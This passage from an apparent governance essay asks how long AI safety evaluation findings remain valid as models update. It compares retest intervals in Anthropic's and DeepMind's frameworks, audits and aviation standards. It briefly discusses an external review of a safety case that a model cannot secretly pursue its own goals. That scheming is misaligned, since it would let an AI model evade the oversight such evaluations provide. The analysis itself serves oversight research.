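The calculations support relying mainly on changes to the model, with a fixed deadline as a backstop. At the drug rate, only about 2% of findings would fail in six months. But with a new version every ten weeks, there would be two updates in that time, and 10% of findings would have failed if q is 5%, or 44% if q is 25%. A six-month deadline alone would be too slow in the second case. The code's weak point is the word "materially", because the developer usually decides which changes are material.

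Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on the calendar, scheduling risk reports every three to six months regardless of releases. The company adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. A report may describe the models as they were up to 30 days earlier, so a finding could be about seven months old before the next report replaces it. That is long enough for three updates at the ten-week pace. The system card for each new model should cover some of the changes in between.

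Shorter intervals between tests can lead to rushed testing, and a rushed test that misses an ability doesn't renew a finding. Anthropic used to require new evaluations every three months. In one round, its staff finished three days late and used the extra time to get better results from the model. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Drugs approved just before a deadline have a higher rate of safety problems, which suggests that rushing is a real danger.

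According to its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an early-warning threshold, models developed before the next regular test will stay below the full danger threshold. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examine the company's safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They object that many of the abilities that would undermine such a case also make a product more useful, so developers want them. They recommend that a developer justify how long its safety case is valid and say what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

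This is a strong objection to a fixed interval for findings about missing abilities. Even with an early-warning threshold, the interval is safe only if a model can't cross the margin that threshold provides before the next test. Suppose the margin is 20 points on some ability scale and models usually gain 14 points a year. Testing every six months leaves plenty of room. But if progress speeds up to 50 points a year, a model could cross the margin in less than five months. The developer would need to base the interval on the fastest progress it considers plausible, not average progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising frequent tests based on a "safety buffer" without explaining how large the buffer is or how it determines the timing.

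Other proposals would make approvals weaken or expire by default. Under DO-330, a standard for software tools used in aviation, a change invalidates the earlier approval unless the applicant shows that it still holds. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends the same default for AI governance documents. It also recommends that each document state which events end its validity, how long it can remain valid, and who is responsible for checking. The paper claims that no current AI instrument does all this, although the EU code comes close. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that an audit's level of assurance should either drop automatically after a material change or lapse after a set time.

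*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes giving each piece of evidence its own expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. This is similar to the retesting table above. Nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions.

All of these rules work best for developers, because a hospital or bank that rents a model may not know when it has changed. Facchini argues that customers should repeat audits when the model changes rather than at fixed intervals. But the same study found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice, and broke that promise in both cases that could be checked. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for checking providers' openness, including whether they repeat and republish safety evaluations after an update.

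Until customers can see every change, they also need a calendar date. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) advises companies to treat a safety certificate as temporary, state which version of the service they tested and when, and repeat the test on a schedule. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. With an update every ten weeks, the service would change five times in that year, and a finding with a q of 25% would have less than a one in four chance of still being true at the end.
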